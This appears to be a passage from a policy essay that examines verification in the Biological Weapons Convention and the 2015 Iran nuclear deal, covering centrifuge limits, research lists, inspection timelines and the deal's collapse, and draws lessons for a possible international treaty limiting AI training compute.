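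The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Its laboratories could claim to be working on vaccines, and inspectors had no right to check. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Negotiators spent several years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

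Members are still discussing the problem. A working group is considering seven subjects, including compliance and verification, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*. The group's August 2026 session ended with a short procedural report and a draft still under revision, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026).

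Quantity limits would help less with microbes than with chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample. AI models are even easier to copy. Controls on producing microbes or models therefore have to take effect before the first dangerous one is made, or at least before it leaves the laboratory.

### Iran's permitted site and quantities

Iran reached its nuclear deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union in July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and in return the other parties lifted many economic sanctions. The main limits began in January 2016. The technical limits are in *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

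| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Place of enrichment | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment or nuclear material | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Production machines at Natanz | 5,060 centrifuges of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |

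These limits reinforced one another. Uranium makes up about 68% of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, so the permitted stockpile contained about 203 kilograms of uranium. Of that, 3.67%, or 7.4 kilograms, was uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a rough benchmark for a bomb. To reach that amount, Iran would have had to enrich much more uranium on its remaining centrifuges. The US government estimated that this would take about a year, long enough for inspectors to notice and for other countries to respond.

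Inspectors could check every limit in the table by counting machines, weighing containers or analysing samples, and they could visit Natanz daily. The annex also let them monitor Iran's stock of centrifuge rotor tubes and its uranium from the production of ore concentrate onwards, so a secret enrichment plant would have needed secret supplies of both tubes and uranium.

### The list of permitted centrifuge research

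A faster centrifuge would have weakened the limit of 5,060 machines, just as a better training method weakens a FLOP limit. The deal therefore included a positive list of centrifuge types. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced types with uranium: the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8. It could also test seven types without uranium, using at most two machines of each. It could not build or test any centrifuge that the deal did not mention.

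The annex also specified the scale and place of the research. Iran could test one IR-5 at a time, or a chain of up to ten IR-4s. All tests with uranium had to take place at a pilot plant at Natanz, while tests without uranium could also take place at a research centre in Tehran. The pipes for the IR-6 and IR-8 had to be welded so that they mixed the enriched uranium back together with the depleted uranium. This let researchers learn how well the machines worked without building up a stock of enriched uranium. AI experiments cannot separate the knowledge from the product in this way, because a training run that shows a method works also produces a model.

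Iran could still design new centrifuges on computers, including at universities, but it needed approval from the Joint Commission, a body made up of all the parties, to build a prototype for mechanical testing. The ABM Treaty's negotiators drew a similar line between laboratory research and field tests at agreed ranges. Separating modelling from building suited centrifuges because a simulated centrifuge cannot enrich uranium. In AI, a small training run is both a simulation of a larger one and a working prototype, so drafters would have to draw the line by the size of the run.

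The deal also closed off other ways to enrich uranium by limiting Iran's enrichment research to gas centrifuges for ten years. A footnote listed excluded methods, such as lasers, and ended with "other such processes that separate uranium isotopes", which covered methods nobody had invented yet. The deal did not fully define each centrifuge type, so the parties still had to agree on a template for describing them before it took effect. Without one, Iran could have redesigned an IR-6 until it was effectively a new machine and kept the old name.

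Some limits were due to loosen on a timetable. The deal's main text, in The Iran Primer's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015), describes limits on specific research for the first eight years and then a "gradual evolution". Halfway through the ninth year, Iran could begin testing groups of up to 30 IR-6s and 30 IR-8s. American opponents of the deal objected that Iran could enrich much faster once the restrictions expired. A fixed timetable in an AI agreement has the same weakness if researchers have not made dangerous systems safe by the chosen date.

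### Weapons work that inspectors could not measure

Section T of the annex is a short negative list of activities that could help Iran design a bomb. It prohibits computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices and work on neutron sources driven by explosives. It also restricts systems that detonate explosives at several points at once, and certain high-speed cameras and x-ray equipment for studying explosions. Iran could use this equipment for non-nuclear purposes if the Joint Commission approved and the work was monitored. Unlike most of the deal, the section has no end date.

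In 2017 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, asked the parties to the Iran nuclear deal to clarify how his agency should verify Section T. Other sections required Iran to make declarations or give inspectors access, he said, but this one did not. Russia maintained that the agency had no authority to verify it. Access alone would not have been enough, since someone could run the banned bomb simulations on an ordinary computer anywhere in the country. Most restrictions on AI research would be similarly hard to verify through access to sites.

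### What inspectors found

At the start of the deal, inspectors confirmed that Iran had got rid of 98% of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and stopped enriching at Fordow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. Until mid-2019, the IAEA's regular reports showed that Iran stayed within the limits on enrichment level and stockpile.

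Most disagreements about compliance in this period concerned loosely worded provisions. In 2016 Iran twice held slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use. Under the annex, Iran's needs "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes", and Iran was to offer any excess for export. Iran argued that an estimate was not a limit. The parties also disagreed about research on IR-6 centrifuges. The annex allowed tests of "intermediate cascades", or linked groups of centrifuges, but did not specify how many centrifuges each could contain. In May 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s and had tested ten of them with uranium, and that discussions about them were continuing.

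Access to undeclared sites caused a longer argument. If the IAEA suspected secret work at such a site, Iran had 14 days to resolve the agency's concerns. The Joint Commission then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to comply, for a total of 24 days. A decision needed five of the commission's eight votes, so the United States, the EU and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and China. This was stronger than the MIRI draft's procedure, under which the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

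American critics said that Iran could clean up a small site in 24 days. Ernest Moniz, then US energy secretary, replied that uranium would leave detectable traces. Later inspections under Iran's other agreements with the IAEA supported him. In 2019, inspectors found particles of processed uranium in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, that had been emptied. The following year, Iran refused access to two other places for months before letting inspectors in, and samples from both contained uranium particles. The traces related to old activities, and Iran never fully explained them. Work that used no nuclear material, such as a computer simulation, would not have left such traces.

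### How the deal collapsed

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected to its expiry dates, its inspection arrangements and its lack of limits on missiles. At the time, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. A year later Iran began to exceed those limits one at a time, starting with the stockpile and the enrichment level. It then abandoned the research limits and resumed enrichment at Fordow. In 2021 it began enriching to 60% and ended the additional monitoring the deal required.

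The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the deal to restore UN sanctions. There was still no settlement in July 2026, when Arms Control Today reported that fighting had marred U.S. and Iranian pledges to end the war and restart nuclear talks.

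Better definitions would probably not have saved the deal, because the United States left for reasons that had little to do with ambiguous wording. But the collapse showed that some limits are easier to restore than others. Iran could, in principle, have shipped its extra uranium abroad again, as it did in 2015, though it would still have had the knowledge it gained from testing better centrifuges. Similarly, if an AI agreement broke down for a year or two, developers would keep the training methods they discovered in that time, even if everyone later returned to the old compute limits.

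### How far the two models fit AI

A purpose test would help an AI treaty cover new methods, but purpose is a poor guide to the danger that worries MIRI. A government that fills shells with sarin intends to harm people, but a company could build a dangerous model while sincerely trying to cure cancer. An AI treaty would do better to restrict projects by their likely effect, as the MIRI draft does when it forbids work that would "materially advance toward ASI". Inspectors would find this harder to judge than a chemical stockpile, because a large training run has many plausible peaceful uses and a tonne of nerve agent has none.

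The Convention's use of lists is easier to adopt. A treaty could ban dangerous work in general terms and separately list the methods that developers must declare. A harmless method that wasn't on the list would then be legal without a permit, which the MIRI whitelist would not allow for larger runs. Unlisted dangerous methods would still be illegal, but inspectors might not look for them. A government that wants to slow AI development and can tolerate some mistakes could reasonably accept this compromise, but it is too weak for MIRI, which cannot accept even one undetected project.

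Officials would also have to update an AI list much faster than the 19 months the Novichok amendment took. In that time, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about sixfold if it fell threefold a year, and about 90-fold if it fell sixteenfold a year.

Inspectors can also weigh and analyse uranium and nerve agents, and sometimes find traces of them years later. The parties to an AI agreement could count and monitor chips much as inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges, but a finished training run may leave nothing to sample. At the speeds assumed earlier, 500 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP within the 24 days that Iran had to resolve a dispute over access.
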